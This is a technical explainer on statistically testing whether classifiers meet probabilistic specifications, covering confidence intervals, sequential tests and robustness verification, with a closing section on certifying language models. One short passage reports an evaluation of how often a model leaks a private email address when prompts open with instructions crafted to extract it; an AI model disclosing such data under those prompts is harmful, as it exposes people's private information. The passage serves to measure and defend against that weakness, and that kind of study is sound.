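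An error in a single frequency is roughly as likely to be upward as downward, and over many samples the errors cancel. They can't cancel in a distance, because a distance is never negative. If chance favours the men in one sample and the women in the next, both samples show a positive distance. The same holds for any two distributions. For each set R, the difference between the sample frequencies equals the true difference on average, but the distance is the largest difference over all the sets in a given sample, and the average of these maxima cannot be smaller than the true maximum.

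The inflation grows with the number of possible outputs because there are more sets to pick from. For a classifier that gives ten labels equally often in both groups, the distance between two samples of 100 averages about 0.17. If the output is a score with many decimal places, every sampled score may be different. The distance is then 1, because the set of scores found in the first group has frequency 1 there and 0 in the second. The tester has to sort such scores into a few ranges to make the comparison meaningful.

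For a fixed, finite set of labels, the inflation shrinks as the groups grow, and the verdict is eventually right if the true distance is not exactly ε. With 1,000 images per group, the fair detector's measured distance exceeds the limit of 0.05 in only about one run in forty.

Requirements of exact equality do not improve in this way. The strictest version of group fairness sets ε to 0, and a fair detector passes it in about one run in eighteen with groups of 100, and less often with larger groups. Kawamoto's formula for equal opportunity, another notion of fairness, also requires a distance of 0. Applied to men and women who are in fact crossing, it requires exactly the same recall for both. With 100 men and 101 women, the recalls can be equal only if the detector detects everyone or no one. At a true recall of 0.9 for both groups, the chance of this is less than one in a billion. A usable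 requirement therefore needs a tolerance considerably larger than the distance that sampling alone produces.

### Robustness and the distance between datasets

Small changes to an image, such as sensor noise or an attacker's edits, may cause a detector to miss a pedestrian that people can still see. Kawamoto expresses robustness against such changes with the knowledge operator K. The formula K(h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ψ) is true of a dataset if recall exceeds 0.9 on every dataset whose images are within distance ε of its own.

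The distance he uses between datasets is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For two datasets of equal size it is easy to describe. Pair each image in one with an image in the other, and note the largest distance between the two members of any pair. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest value that this maximum can have, over all ways of forming the pairs. For distributions in general, a coupling takes the place of the pairing. A coupling is a plan for moving probability from the places where the first distribution has it to the places where the second does, and the distance between μ₀ and μ₁ is

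W(μ₀, μ₁) = the minimum, over all couplings, of the greatest distance that any probability moves.

If the formula with K is true of the sample, then recall exceeds 0.9 on all datasets near the sample. If the true distribution were one of these datasets, the tester would have proved, without statistics, that the detector satisfies the recall requirement itself.

A distribution with half of its probability at 0 and half at 1 shows why this does not work. A sample of 100 items splits evenly with probability 0.08. Otherwise one point has too many items, and the surplus has to move to the other point, over a distance of 1. The size of the surplus doesn't matter, so a sample of 10,000 with 5,001 zeros and 4,999 ones is at distance 1 from the true distribution, just like a sample of only zeros. An even split becomes less likely as the sample grows, so for large samples the distance is almost certainly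 1.

The same problem arises with photographs. Suppose that every night image differs from every day image by more than ε. Then every dataset within ε of the sample has the same share of night images as the sample, because a change of at most ε cannot turn a night image into a day image or the reverse. If 212 of the 1,000 sampled images are night images and the true share is 0.2, the true distribution is not within ε of the sample. The shortcut therefore works only if the sample frequencies exactly match the true probabilities, which is as unlikely here as it was for P_0.95.

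Mathematicians who study this distance have found the same obstacle. *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2018) considers a distribution spread evenly over the first and last thirds of the interval from 0 to 1, with nothing in between. The sample's share in the first third generally differs slightly from one half, so some probability has to cross the gap, and the distance is at least 1/3. The sample still converges to the true distribution in the usual, weaker sense, as the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem guarantees. *Adversarial flows* (2024) gives an even simpler example, a sequence of distributions that place probability 1/n at the point 1 and the rest at 0. The probability at 1 vanishes as n grows, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance from the distribution that has everything at 0 is always 1, because it depends on how far probability has to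 move and not on how much of it moves.

If a distribution has no gaps, the distance does go to 0. *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance* (García Trillos and Slepčev, 2014) proves this for distributions on a bounded, connected region whose density stays between two positive limits. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the distance is with high probability at most a constant times (ln n / n)^(1/d). The bound is of little use for images. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 2^d times as many items, and an image with 3,072 colour values has 3,072 dimensions, so the tester would need about 10^925 times as many photographs. Photographs also fail the density condition, since most combinations of pixels are noise that a car's camera never records.

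One could instead use the ordinary Wasserstein distance, which averages the movement rather than taking the maximum. In the two-point example it goes to 0, because a small surplus adds little to the average. But in many dimensions it shrinks about as slowly, at the rate 1/n^(1/d). It also makes the requirement stricter, because a detector must then withstand an attacker who leaves most images alone and changes a few beyond recognition, as long as the average change stays within the limit.

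### A proof around each sampled item

The usual repair gives up the idea that the true distribution lies near the sample, and turns robustness into a property of single items. Define a new static formula:

- ρ: the detector reports a pedestrian in this image and in every image within ε of it.

If such small changes never alter whether a person would see a pedestrian, an attacker can minimize recall on a dataset by treating each pedestrian image separately and making the detector miss the pedestrian wherever a small change can do so. The lowest recall over all nearby datasets is therefore the share of pedestrian images that satisfy ρ. In the table of ten images, recall was 7/8. If a slight change to image 9 would make the detector miss its pedestrian, and no other detection is vulnerable, the lowest recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

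*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the general fact behind this. The worst average loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of a given distribution equals the average, over items from that distribution, of the worst loss within ε of each item. The proof covers losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives further conditions under which the two quantities are equal.

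The requirement with K can now be written as h ⊃ P_(0.9, 1] ρ, a static formula that does not refer to the infinitely many nearby datasets. It is an ordinary conditional threshold, and the number of sampled pedestrian images that satisfy ρ follows a binomial distribution. The plug-in verdict is eventually correct as the sample grows, if the true share is not exactly 0.9.

The tester still has to find out whether a given image satisfies ρ. The verifiers described in the previous section can prove that the detector's output stays the same near one image, a task that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) calls local robustness verification. To establish ρ, the tester also has to check that the detector's output on the original image is correct.

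A single such proof is of limited interest. Designers would ideally like to know about the surroundings of all relevant inputs, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out in proposing to verify groups of inputs together. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the fraction of inputs that a verifier certifies as robust. This fraction is the frequency of ρ in the sample, and the 60.28% in the previous section is one example. For the distribution, the corresponding quantity is a probability. Mu and Lim define adversarial robustness as the probability that a randomly chosen input is classified correctly and has no harmful neighbour.

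The definition in *Cascading Robustness Verification* is for complete verifiers, which always end with a proof or a counterexample. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, contrast them with incomplete verifiers, which are faster but may fail to prove a true property. A complete verifier with a time limit has the same weakness. If a verifier examines 1,000 pedestrian images and finds proofs for 930 and counterexamples for 40, but runs out of time on the other 30, the share that satisfies ρ is between 0.93 and 0.96. The sample satisfies "robust recall exceeds 0.9", but the tester cannot tell whether even the sample exceeds a threshold of 0.95.

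A cautious tester counts the 30 unresolved images as failures. The statement "the verifier finds a proof for this image within its time limit" is itself a static formula, so its frequency approaches a true probability, which can't be greater than the probability of ρ. Unresolved images can therefore make the detector look worse than it is but never better, and only the sampling can produce a false pass. Attacks that search for a harmful change give an upper limit on the probability of ρ, since an image that survives one attack may still fail under a better one. Mu and Lim observe that the gap between the lower and upper limits often remains large. They propose using hypothesis tests to estimate the probability of failure under small changes. This requires no proofs, but it can't rule out a harmful change, because one can exist and still be too rare for random trials to find.

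### Data missing from the sample

Kawamoto warns in a footnote that, because a test dataset is finite, it may not include items that the true distribution produces with very small probability. For example, an item of probability 0.001 is absent from one draw with probability 0.999, and from 1,000 independent draws with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37.

Missing one such item hardly affects whether a threshold is met, because the item changes the true recall by at most about a thousandth if every image shows a pedestrian. But the sample may miss many such items. If the distribution consists of 1,000 kinds of scene, each with a probability of 0.001, each kind has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, so on average the missing kinds account for 37% of the total probability.

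In practice the tester doesn't know the probabilities of the kinds, nor even how many kinds there are. It is still possible to estimate the total probability of the unseen ones, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. Count the kinds that occur exactly once in the sample. If there are N₁ of them among n draws, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability is

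N₁ / n.

This estimate works because a draw's kind is missing from the other n − 1 draws exactly when that kind occurred once in the sample. N₁/n is therefore the share of draws that would have been new to a tester who had only the other n − 1, which makes it a fair estimate of how often the next draw will be new. If p_i is the probability of kind i, the unseen probability is on average the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^n over all kinds, while N₁/n is on average the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). The second sum is larger, but never by more than 1/n. In the example with 1,000 equally likely kinds, about 368 of them occur exactly once in 1,000 draws, so the estimate is about 0.37, which matches the unseen probability.

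Suppose the tester sorts 1,000 pedestrian images by weather, light, type of road and what the pedestrian is doing, and finds 60 combinations that occur only once. The estimated probability that the next pedestrian image shows a new combination is then 0.06. The tester doesn't have to subtract 0.06 from the recall, because each of those 60 images was itself new compared with the rest of the sample, so they can represent the unseen ones. If the detector missed 12 of the 60, then by the same reasoning the estimated probability that the next pedestrian image shows a new combination and is missed is 12/1,000. The overall recall already includes these 12 misses.

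The estimate depends heavily on how the tester sorts the images. If every photograph counts as its own kind, all 1,000 occur once and the estimate is 1. This is correct, because practically every photograph the cars take in future will be new, but it is not informative. With very broad kinds, such as "day" and "night", the estimate is 0 and doesn't reflect what is missing within each kind.

The sample contains almost none of the images in the true distribution, so the two are also far apart in total variation. The set R of all images not in the sample has frequency 0 in the sample but true probability close to 1, so the distance is close to 1. (With finitely many possible images, as Kawamoto assumes, the distance does go to 0, but only with samples large enough to contain nearly everything the cars are likely to meet.) The recall on the sample can still be very close to the true recall, because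 recall depends on the set of pedestrian images and the subset that the detector catches, both of which the tester fixed before drawing the sample, whereas R was chosen by looking at the sample.

The missing images matter much more if the requirement is that the detector never miss a pedestrian. All of the detector's failures may occur in kinds of scene that the sample doesn't contain. N₁/n estimates the total probability of those kinds but gives no information about what they look like.

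## Bounding the chance of a wrong verdict

Suppose the detector's true recall is 0.88, which violates the requirement. In a random sample of 100 pedestrian images, it may still detect 91 or more and pass. The binomial probabilities of 91 through 100 detections sum to 0.226, so the plug-in verdict is wrong for about 23% of such samples.

This mistake is a false pass, a verdict of "satisfied" when the true distribution violates the specification. A false fail is a verdict of "violated" when the true distribution satisfies it. A false pass may put a car with a dangerous detector on the road, while a false fail wastes the developers' time and money.

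### How the errors depend on the sample

From here on, n is the number of pedestrian images. The probability of a wrong plug-in verdict on "recall exceeds 0.9" depends on n and on the true recall:

| True recall | Possible error | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | false pass | 6% | below 0.1% |
| 0.88 | false pass | 23% | 2% |
| 0.89 | false pass | 33% | 14% |
| 0.91 | false fail | 41% | 15% |
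| 0.92 | false fail | 28% | 1% |
| 0.95 | false fail | 3% | below 0.1% |

With 10,000 images, all six errors are below 0.1%. The typical error of a frequency is proportional to 1/√n, so a detector half as far from the threshold needs about four times as many images for the same reliability.

The tester cannot use this table directly without knowing the true recall. A useful guarantee must hold for every possible recall, including exactly 0.9, where the plug-in verdict is wrong nearly half the time.

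One remedy is to raise the pass mark. If the detector must catch at least 96 of the 100 pedestrians, a detector with a recall of 0.9 passes only 2.4% of the time, and a worse one passes even less often. But a good detector with a recall of 0.95 fails 56% of the time. With n fixed, changing the pass mark makes one kind of error less likely and the other more likely. The tester can draw more images, allow the answer "undecided", or accept either verdict for detectors close to the threshold.

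### Sample sizes from the Okamoto bound

The simplest guarantee limits how far the measured recall p̂ can be from the true recall p. Masashi Okamoto proved such a limit for binomial counts in 1959, and Wassily Hoeffding later generalised it. The argument has three steps:

1. Score each image 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss. If p̂ is too high by ε or more, the total score exceeds n·p by at least n·ε. For any s > 0, the quantity e^(s·(total − n·p)) is then at least e^(s·n·ε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c, which is Markov's inequality.
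2. Because the images are independent, the average of this quantity is a product of n equal factors, one per image. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(s²/8).
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(−s·n·ε + n·s²/8). The choice s = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for a measured recall that is too low, so p̂ is off by ε or more in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep this below a chosen error probability δ, the tester needs

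n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an ε of 0.05 takes 738 pedestrian images and an ε of 0.01 takes 18,445, because the number required is proportional to 1/ε². Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles the number. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, uses the same formula with ε = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, which requires 3,800,452 samples.

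They derive the bound from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a stronger guarantee for the same number of samples. Suppose the detector computes a score for each image and reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds a cut-off. Okamoto's bound covers the recall at one cut-off chosen in advance. The stronger inequality covers the recalls at all cut-offs at once, so with 738 images we can be 95% confident that every measured recall is within 0.05 of its true value.

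### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Okamoto's bound has to hold for every true recall, including one half, where the counts vary most. The counts vary less near 0.9, so the bound requires more images than necessary there. In 1934, the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a confidence interval that uses the exact binomial probabilities instead.

Suppose the detector catches 93 of 100 pedestrians. The lower end of the 95% interval is 0.861, the recall at which the probability of 93 or more detections is 0.025. The upper end is 0.971, the recall at which the probability of 93 or fewer is 0.025. The true recall lies below the interval only if the count is unusually high, and above it only if the count is unusually low. Each of these has a probability of at most 0.025, so the interval misses the true recall in at most 5% of samples, whatever that recall is.

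The tester's verdict on "recall exceeds 0.9" is "satisfied" if the whole interval lies above 0.9, "violated" if none of it does, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Detections | Plug-in verdict | 95% interval | Verdict from the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | violated | 0.47 to 0.997 | undecided |
| 93 of 100 | satisfied | 0.861 to 0.971 | undecided |
| 930 of 1,000 | satisfied | 0.912 to 0.945 | satisfied |

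The first row comes from the ten images at the beginning, which are compatible with almost any recall above one half. The other two rows have the same measured recall, but only the larger sample supports the claim that the true recall exceeds 0.9. Okamoto's bound would not support that claim even with 1,000 images, because its interval, 0.887 to 0.973, extends below 0.9.

With 100 images, the verdict is "satisfied" at 96 or more detections and "violated" at 83 or fewer. For the detector with a true recall of 0.88, the interval reduces false passes from 23% of samples to 0.5%. However, the tester correctly rejects this detector in only 9% of samples, leaving the other 91% undecided until there is more data.

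In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend Clopper–Pearson because it needs fewer samples, and advise against using Okamoto's bound to estimate probabilities at all. For ε = 0.01 at 95% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 18,445 samples, while Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, and fewer if the true probability is far from one half.

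### Intervals that miss their stated coverage

Budde and colleagues work in statistical model checking, where researchers have tested logical formulas on samples for more than two decades. The data items in this field are simulated runs. An engineer writes a model of a system, such as a computer network with random delays. A program then simulates the model many times and counts the runs that satisfy a formula such as "the message arrives within ten steps". Younes and Simmons (2006) write in *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* that such a method cannot guarantee a correct verdict, but it can bound the probability of an incorrect one.

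The bound is only worth something if the statistical method is sound, meaning that its actual error rate never exceeds the stated one. Many methods in common use are not. The best-known interval in textbooks is, for 95% confidence,

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that frequencies from large samples approximately follow a bell curve. When the true probability is near 0 or 1, binomial counts are lopsided and the approximation is poor for moderate n. The formula also uses p̂ to estimate the uncertainty in p̂. If the detector catches all 100 pedestrians, the square root is 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 1, which wrongly implies that the detector never fails.

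This affects the running example too. With 95 detections out of 100, the textbook interval runs from 0.907 to 0.993, so the verdict is "satisfied". But a detector whose recall is exactly 0.9 gets at least 95 detections with probability 0.058, more than twice the 0.025 chance of a false pass that a 95% interval should allow at most.

More refined intervals, such as Wilson's, reach the stated coverage on average over all values of p. For some values the coverage is too low, and a tester's detector may have one of those values. Budde and colleagues therefore require the stated coverage for every p.

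A survey of existing tools' default methods found that, of eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those five used Okamoto's wasteful bound. Of ten tools that could choose the number of runs to reach a given precision, only two used a sound method. PRISM, a well-known model checker, computes a confidence interval by default when the user asks for a probability, and the survey lists that interval as unsound.

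Averages, such as a classifier's average loss, can be harder to estimate than probabilities, because a rare but very large loss can dominate them. In an example by Budde and colleagues, where an outcome with probability 1/1,000 accounts for the average, the textbook 95% interval from 500 samples contained the true value only 39% of the time. This is roughly what one should expect, since the chance that 500 samples contain no such outcome is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. If the losses have no upper limit, no method can guarantee its coverage from samples alone. If they lie between a and b, Hoeffding's version of the bound applies, but it requires (b − a)² times as many samples as for a probability.

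### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Labelling images is expensive, so a tester may want to compute the interval after each image and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. Stopping this way can push the error rate above the stated one, even if each interval is sound on its own.

Suppose the tester stops when the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is at most 0.1 wide. If the detector catches every pedestrian, this happens after 36 images, with an interval from 0.903 to 1. If it misses one of those 36 pedestrians but no others, the tester stops after 54 images, with an interval from 0.901 to 0.9995. In both cases the verdict is "satisfied". A detector with a recall of exactly 0.9 catches the first 36 pedestrians with probability 0.9^36, or 0.0225. It reaches the other stopping point with probability 36 × 0.1 × 0.9^53, or 0.0135. The two probabilities add up to a false pass in 3.6% of runs,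 compared with at most 2.5% if the sample size were fixed in advance.

This happens because the interval is narrowest when p̂ is close to 1, so a lucky streak ends the test early and an unlucky one prolongs it. Budde and colleagues describe sound alternatives. The tester can calculate the sample size in advance for the worst case, a frequency of one half, or use part of the permitted error on a rough first interval and then calculate the sample size for the worst recall within it. If the rough interval is 0.85 to 0.97, the worst case is 0.85, which requires far fewer images than one half.

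### Tests with an indifference region

To decide about a single threshold, the tester can use a hypothesis test instead of an interval. The test keeps the probability of a false fail to at most α and the probability of a false pass to at most β, say 0.05 each.

No test can keep both limits right up to the threshold. The probability of passing changes continuously with the true recall, so it cannot jump from at most 0.05 at a recall of 0.9 to at least 0.95 just above it. The usual solution, described in Legay and Delahaye's overview *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), is an indifference region around the threshold. With a region from 0.88 to 0.92, the test must have a probability of at least 0.95 of failing a detector whose recall is 0.88 or less, and of passing one whose recall is 0.92 or more. The tester accepts either verdict for recalls in between.

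The simplest such test is a single sampling plan, defined by a sample size and a pass mark. Håkan Younes, who developed much of this approach, uses a computer search to find the smallest sample that meets both limits. For the region from 0.88 to 0.92, testing the detector on 613 pedestrian images and passing it if it misses at most 60 keeps both error probabilities just below 0.05.

A pass from this test supports "recall exceeds 0.88", which is less than the specification requires. If the tester insists on 0.9, the region must start at 0.90 or higher, for example running from 0.90 to 0.94. This takes about 500 images, but the test may fail a detector with a recall of 0.92, even though it meets the requirement.

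The side of the threshold on which the region lies also matters. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) places it above the threshold θ. The paper's tool, PROVERO, answers "yes" with high probability if the share of bad inputs is at most θ, and "no" with high probability if it is more than θ + η. It may give either answer if the share is above θ but no more than θ + η. If the detector's miss rate must not exceed 0.1 and η = 0.02, setting θ to 0.1 could let through a miss rate of 0.11, so a strict tester would set θ to 0.08.

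They also show why it is better not to estimate the share precisely before deciding. For θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and an error probability of 0.01, estimating the share with a standard bound would take over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for one large network. Their choice of bound explains part of this, since Okamoto's bound needs about 10.6 million samples. PROVERO instead runs a series of tests that can end early when the true share is far from the threshold.

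If the test set is already finished, the number of images is fixed, so lower error limits require a wider region. With 100 images and a region from 0.88 to 0.92, the plug-in verdict has errors of 23% and 28%, and moving the pass mark cannot bring both down to 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

A single sampling plan uses all 613 images even if the detector misses the first 61 pedestrians. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the tester checks one image at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Wald's stopping rule accounts for these repeated checks, unlike the rule of sampling until the interval is narrow.

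Write p₀ for the upper end of the indifference region, 0.92, and p₁ for the lower end, 0.88. After m images with d detections, the test computes how much more probable the results are with a recall of p₁ than with p₀:

ratio = [p₁^d · (1 − p₁)^(m−d)] / [p₀^d · (1 − p₀)^(m−d)].

A large ratio is evidence for the low recall. The detector fails when the ratio reaches A = (1 − β)/α, and passes when it falls to B = β/(1 − α). Legay and Delahaye print this rule with the two verdicts swapped, which would pass the bad detectors.

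With α = β = 0.05, A is 19 and B is 1/19, or 0.0526. Each detection multiplies the ratio by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.957, and each miss multiplies it by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5. A miss therefore cancels about nine detections. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrians in images 9, 30 and 74 and catches all the others:

| After image | Detections | Misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 28 | 2 | 0.65 |
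| 74 | 71 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 96 | 93 | 3 | 0.054 |
| 97 | 94 | 3 | 0.052 |

After image 97 the ratio is below 0.0526, so the detector passes. The tester has labelled 97 pedestrian images instead of 613. The fastest pass takes 67 detections in a row, and the fastest fail takes eight misses.

By Wald's approximations, a test takes roughly 130 images on average if the true recall is 0.95, roughly 300 if it is 0.92 or 0.88, and roughly 500 if it is close to 0.9. When the true recall is near the threshold, a run can take more than 613 images, though it ends eventually with probability 1.

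Every run that ends in a fail is at least A times as probable with a recall of 0.88 as with 0.92. The probabilities of these runs at 0.88 add up to at most 1, so the probability of a false fail at 0.92 is at most 1/A. By the same reasoning, the probability of a false pass at 0.88 is at most B. With A = 19, the guaranteed limit on false fails is 0.0526, slightly more than the intended 0.05. Legay and Delahaye report an example with intended errors of 0.2 and 0.1, where the guaranteed limits are 0.222 and 0.125, but the observed error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were 0.175 and 0.082. A tester who wants a proven limit of 0.05 can use A = 20 and B = 1/20, which would have lengthened the run above by one image.

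The chance of a wrong verdict has no such limit inside the indifference region. For example, a detector with a recall of 0.89 violates the requirement but passes this test in about one run in six.

### Errors in compound formulas

A specification often combines several thresholds. Suppose recall must exceed 0.9 on sunny days and on snowy days, and the tester checks each condition with a separate test that has error limits of 0.05.

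If the detector satisfies both conditions, either test can produce a false fail. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false fail is up to 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975. If the detector violates a condition, it can pass overall only if the test of that condition wrongly passes, so the probability of a false pass is still at most 0.05. For a conjunction, the limits on false fails therefore add up, while the limit on false passes is the largest of the individual limits.

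Legay and Delahaye, who credit their rules for compound formulas to Younes, give the smallest individual limit as the limit on false fails. The calculation above shows that this can't be right. They argue that a verdict of "not satisfied" means one of the tests has failed, but any of the tests could be the one that failed by mistake.

With ten weather conditions instead of two, a detector that satisfies all of them could still fail the test with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. Negating a formula turns false passes into false fails and vice versa, so when conditions are joined by "or", the chance of a false pass grows with the number of conditions.

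Tests on the same images are not independent, so the exact probability that at least one of them is wrong is hard to calculate. But it is never more than the sum of their individual error probabilities (the union bound), so the tester can divide the permitted error among the tests. If ten recall estimates should all be within 0.05 of their true values with 95% confidence, each gets δ = 0.005, and Okamoto's formula gives 1,199 images per condition instead of the 738 for a single recall.

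*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) studies models with thousands of unknown probabilities. The usual practice is to divide the allowed chance of error equally among them. The paper reduces the number of samples by up to a factor of about 100, partly through better confidence intervals and partly by giving little or none of that allowance to probabilities that matter less for the property. In a simple case, a specification that mentions both recall and miss rate needs only one interval and one share of the allowance, because the miss rate is one minus the recall.

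When a tester compares groups, it helps to treat their probabilities together. Suppose the tester has 1,000 images each of men and women and wants to estimate the difference in a detector's recall between the two groups. With a separate Okamoto interval for each group and the allowed error probability split equally between them, the estimated difference may be off by up to 0.094. Applying Hoeffding's bound directly to the difference reduces this to 0.061, because the largest errors in both groups are unlikely to occur together and in opposite directions. In *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019) do something similar for sequential tests by extending the indifference region to several probabilities at once and looking for the pair of cases, one on each side of it, that are hardest to tell apart.

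Nested probabilities are harder to check. Kawamoto's grammar excludes them, but testers may want to require, for example, that more than 90% of pedestrian images be "stable", meaning that the detector still reports the pedestrian at least 99% of the time when random noise is added to the image. The tester can only judge whether an image is stable by testing a sample of noisy versions, and this inner test is sometimes wrong.

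Let the inner test wrongly reject a stable image with probability at most α′ and wrongly accept an unstable one with probability at most β′. If a share p of the images is stable, the share that the inner test accepts is at least p(1 − α′) and at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β′). For an outer indifference region from 0.88 to 0.92, this has the following effect:

| Inner errors | Highest share accepted if p = 0.88 | Lowest share accepted if p = 0.92 |
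|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| 0.05 | 0.886 | 0.874 |

With inner errors of 0.01, the gap the outer test must detect shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.03, which almost doubles the number of images needed. With inner errors of 0.05, the two values cross, and the outer test cannot reliably separate a detector that satisfies the requirement from one that violates it, however many images it uses. Images whose own probability falls within the inner test's indifference region make the problem worse, because the inner test may accept or reject them with any probability. Each outer image also needs its own set of noisy versions, so the total number of samples multiplies with every level of nesting.

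### Certifying language models

Researchers now use these methods to certify language models. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such specifications. A user writes a program that draws a random prompt, sends it to the model and has a judge mark the answer as acceptable or not. Lumos runs the program n times and computes a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable answer, by default with the Clopper–Pearson method. Earlier certifiers each handled a single property, such as bias, reading comprehension or AI agents' choice of tools, and Lumos can express several of these in one language.

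In a specification for conversations, the prompts come from a graph whose nodes are questions that invite harmful answers and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random question, then a neighbour of it, then a neighbour of that one, and asks the model all three in turn. The conversation is acceptable only if all three answers are safe. This condition is a conjunction, but errors don't add up here as they did above, because the conjunction is part of the static formula. Each conversation gives one result, so the tester estimates a single probability.

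The intervals are valid only if the runs are independent and identically distributed, so Lumos sets two conditions for every external tool. A tool must not carry anything over from one run to the next, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each run. The tool's behaviour must also stay the same throughout the test.

The main case study concerns driving. The program chooses a scene, a simulator renders it as an image, and a model that accepts images and text answers a question about it. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models with seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, on three questions in two kinds of weather. They state that each interval comes from 200 samples at 95% confidence. The intervals for the probability of a correct answer are:

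| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 0.89 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 0.19 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 0.58 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.63 |
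| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

If the requirement were a probability above 0.9, none of the twelve intervals would support the verdict "satisfied". Chaudhary and colleagues emphasise Qwen2-VL's answers about turning right in the rain, which they call unsafe. But the correct answer to that question is always "yes", and in the example they show, the model is too cautious, advising against turning because of poor visibility. LLaVA's low score on stopping in clear weather is more worrying, since in one of those scenes it recommended driving on towards a barrier. The interval still doesn't show how often LLaVA misses a barrier, because the score also counts needless stops as errors.

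The sample size of 200 is slightly doubtful. Chaudhary and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL's measured accuracy on right turns in clear weather was 83.2%, which is impossible with 200 samples but is exactly 208 out of 250. The interval from 0.50 to 0.62 is also narrower than the Clopper–Pearson method allows with 200 samples, but would fit 250. Separately, the 95% confidence applies to each of the twelve intervals, not to the whole table. If each interval missed its true value with probability 0.05, independently of the others, at least one would miss with probability 0.46. Neither problem casts doubt on the largest differences, such as the one between Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather and in rain.

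A further study examines how often a model reveals a private email address when the prompt begins with instructions designed to make it do so. For each prompt, a verifier called Beaver computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model keeps the address private, taking into account all the answers it could generate. Each prompt therefore has a pair of bounds instead of a yes or no. Lumos averages these bounds over 50 prompts and adds a margin that depends on how much they vary.

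Averaged over ten such specifications, the interval for Qwen-3 with four billion parameters is 0.52 to 0.76. From this, Chaudhary and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the model has at least a 24% chance of revealing the address. But the 95% applies to the interval for each specification, and they do not show that it also holds for the average. When they instead drew one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. The two results are compatible because the default settings exclude some possible answers or make them much less likely.

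## What a verdict from a sample can claim

Suppose the detector catches 930 of 1,000 pedestrians. The 95% interval then lies above 0.9, and the verdict is "satisfied". This does not prove that the true recall exceeds 0.9. A detector with a recall of 0.5 could also catch 930 of 1,000, although the probability is below 10^−190. The sample rules out only a recall of 0, because the detector caught someone, and a recall of 1, because it missed someone.

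Most evidence in logic works by excluding possibilities. But Genin and Kelly (2017) point out in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that a random sample is often logically compatible with every distribution under consideration. They ask which claims a tester can still establish if we allow some chance of error.

### Claims that a sample can verify

Someone who watches an unknown program run can verify that it halts, by waiting until it does, but however long they watch, they can't verify that it will run for ever. Some claims can therefore be verified without error even though their negations can't, and the same asymmetry appears in statistics.

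Genin and Kelly call a statistical claim verifiable if, for every error limit α above 0, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, with two properties:

- If the claim is false, the probability that the test declares it true is at most α at every sample size.
- If the claim is true, the probability that the test declares it true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A claim is refutable if its negation is verifiable. If a test doesn't return "satisfied", the result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the claim is violated.

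Their theorem is that a claim is verifiable exactly when it is open, meaning that whenever a distribution satisfies the claim, all distributions close enough to it do too. "Recall exceeds 0.9" is open, because if a distribution has a recall of 0.93, any distribution whose recall differs by less than 0.03 also satisfies the claim. "Recall is at least 0.9" is not open, because a recall of exactly 0.9 satisfies it but any recall below 0.9, however close, does not.

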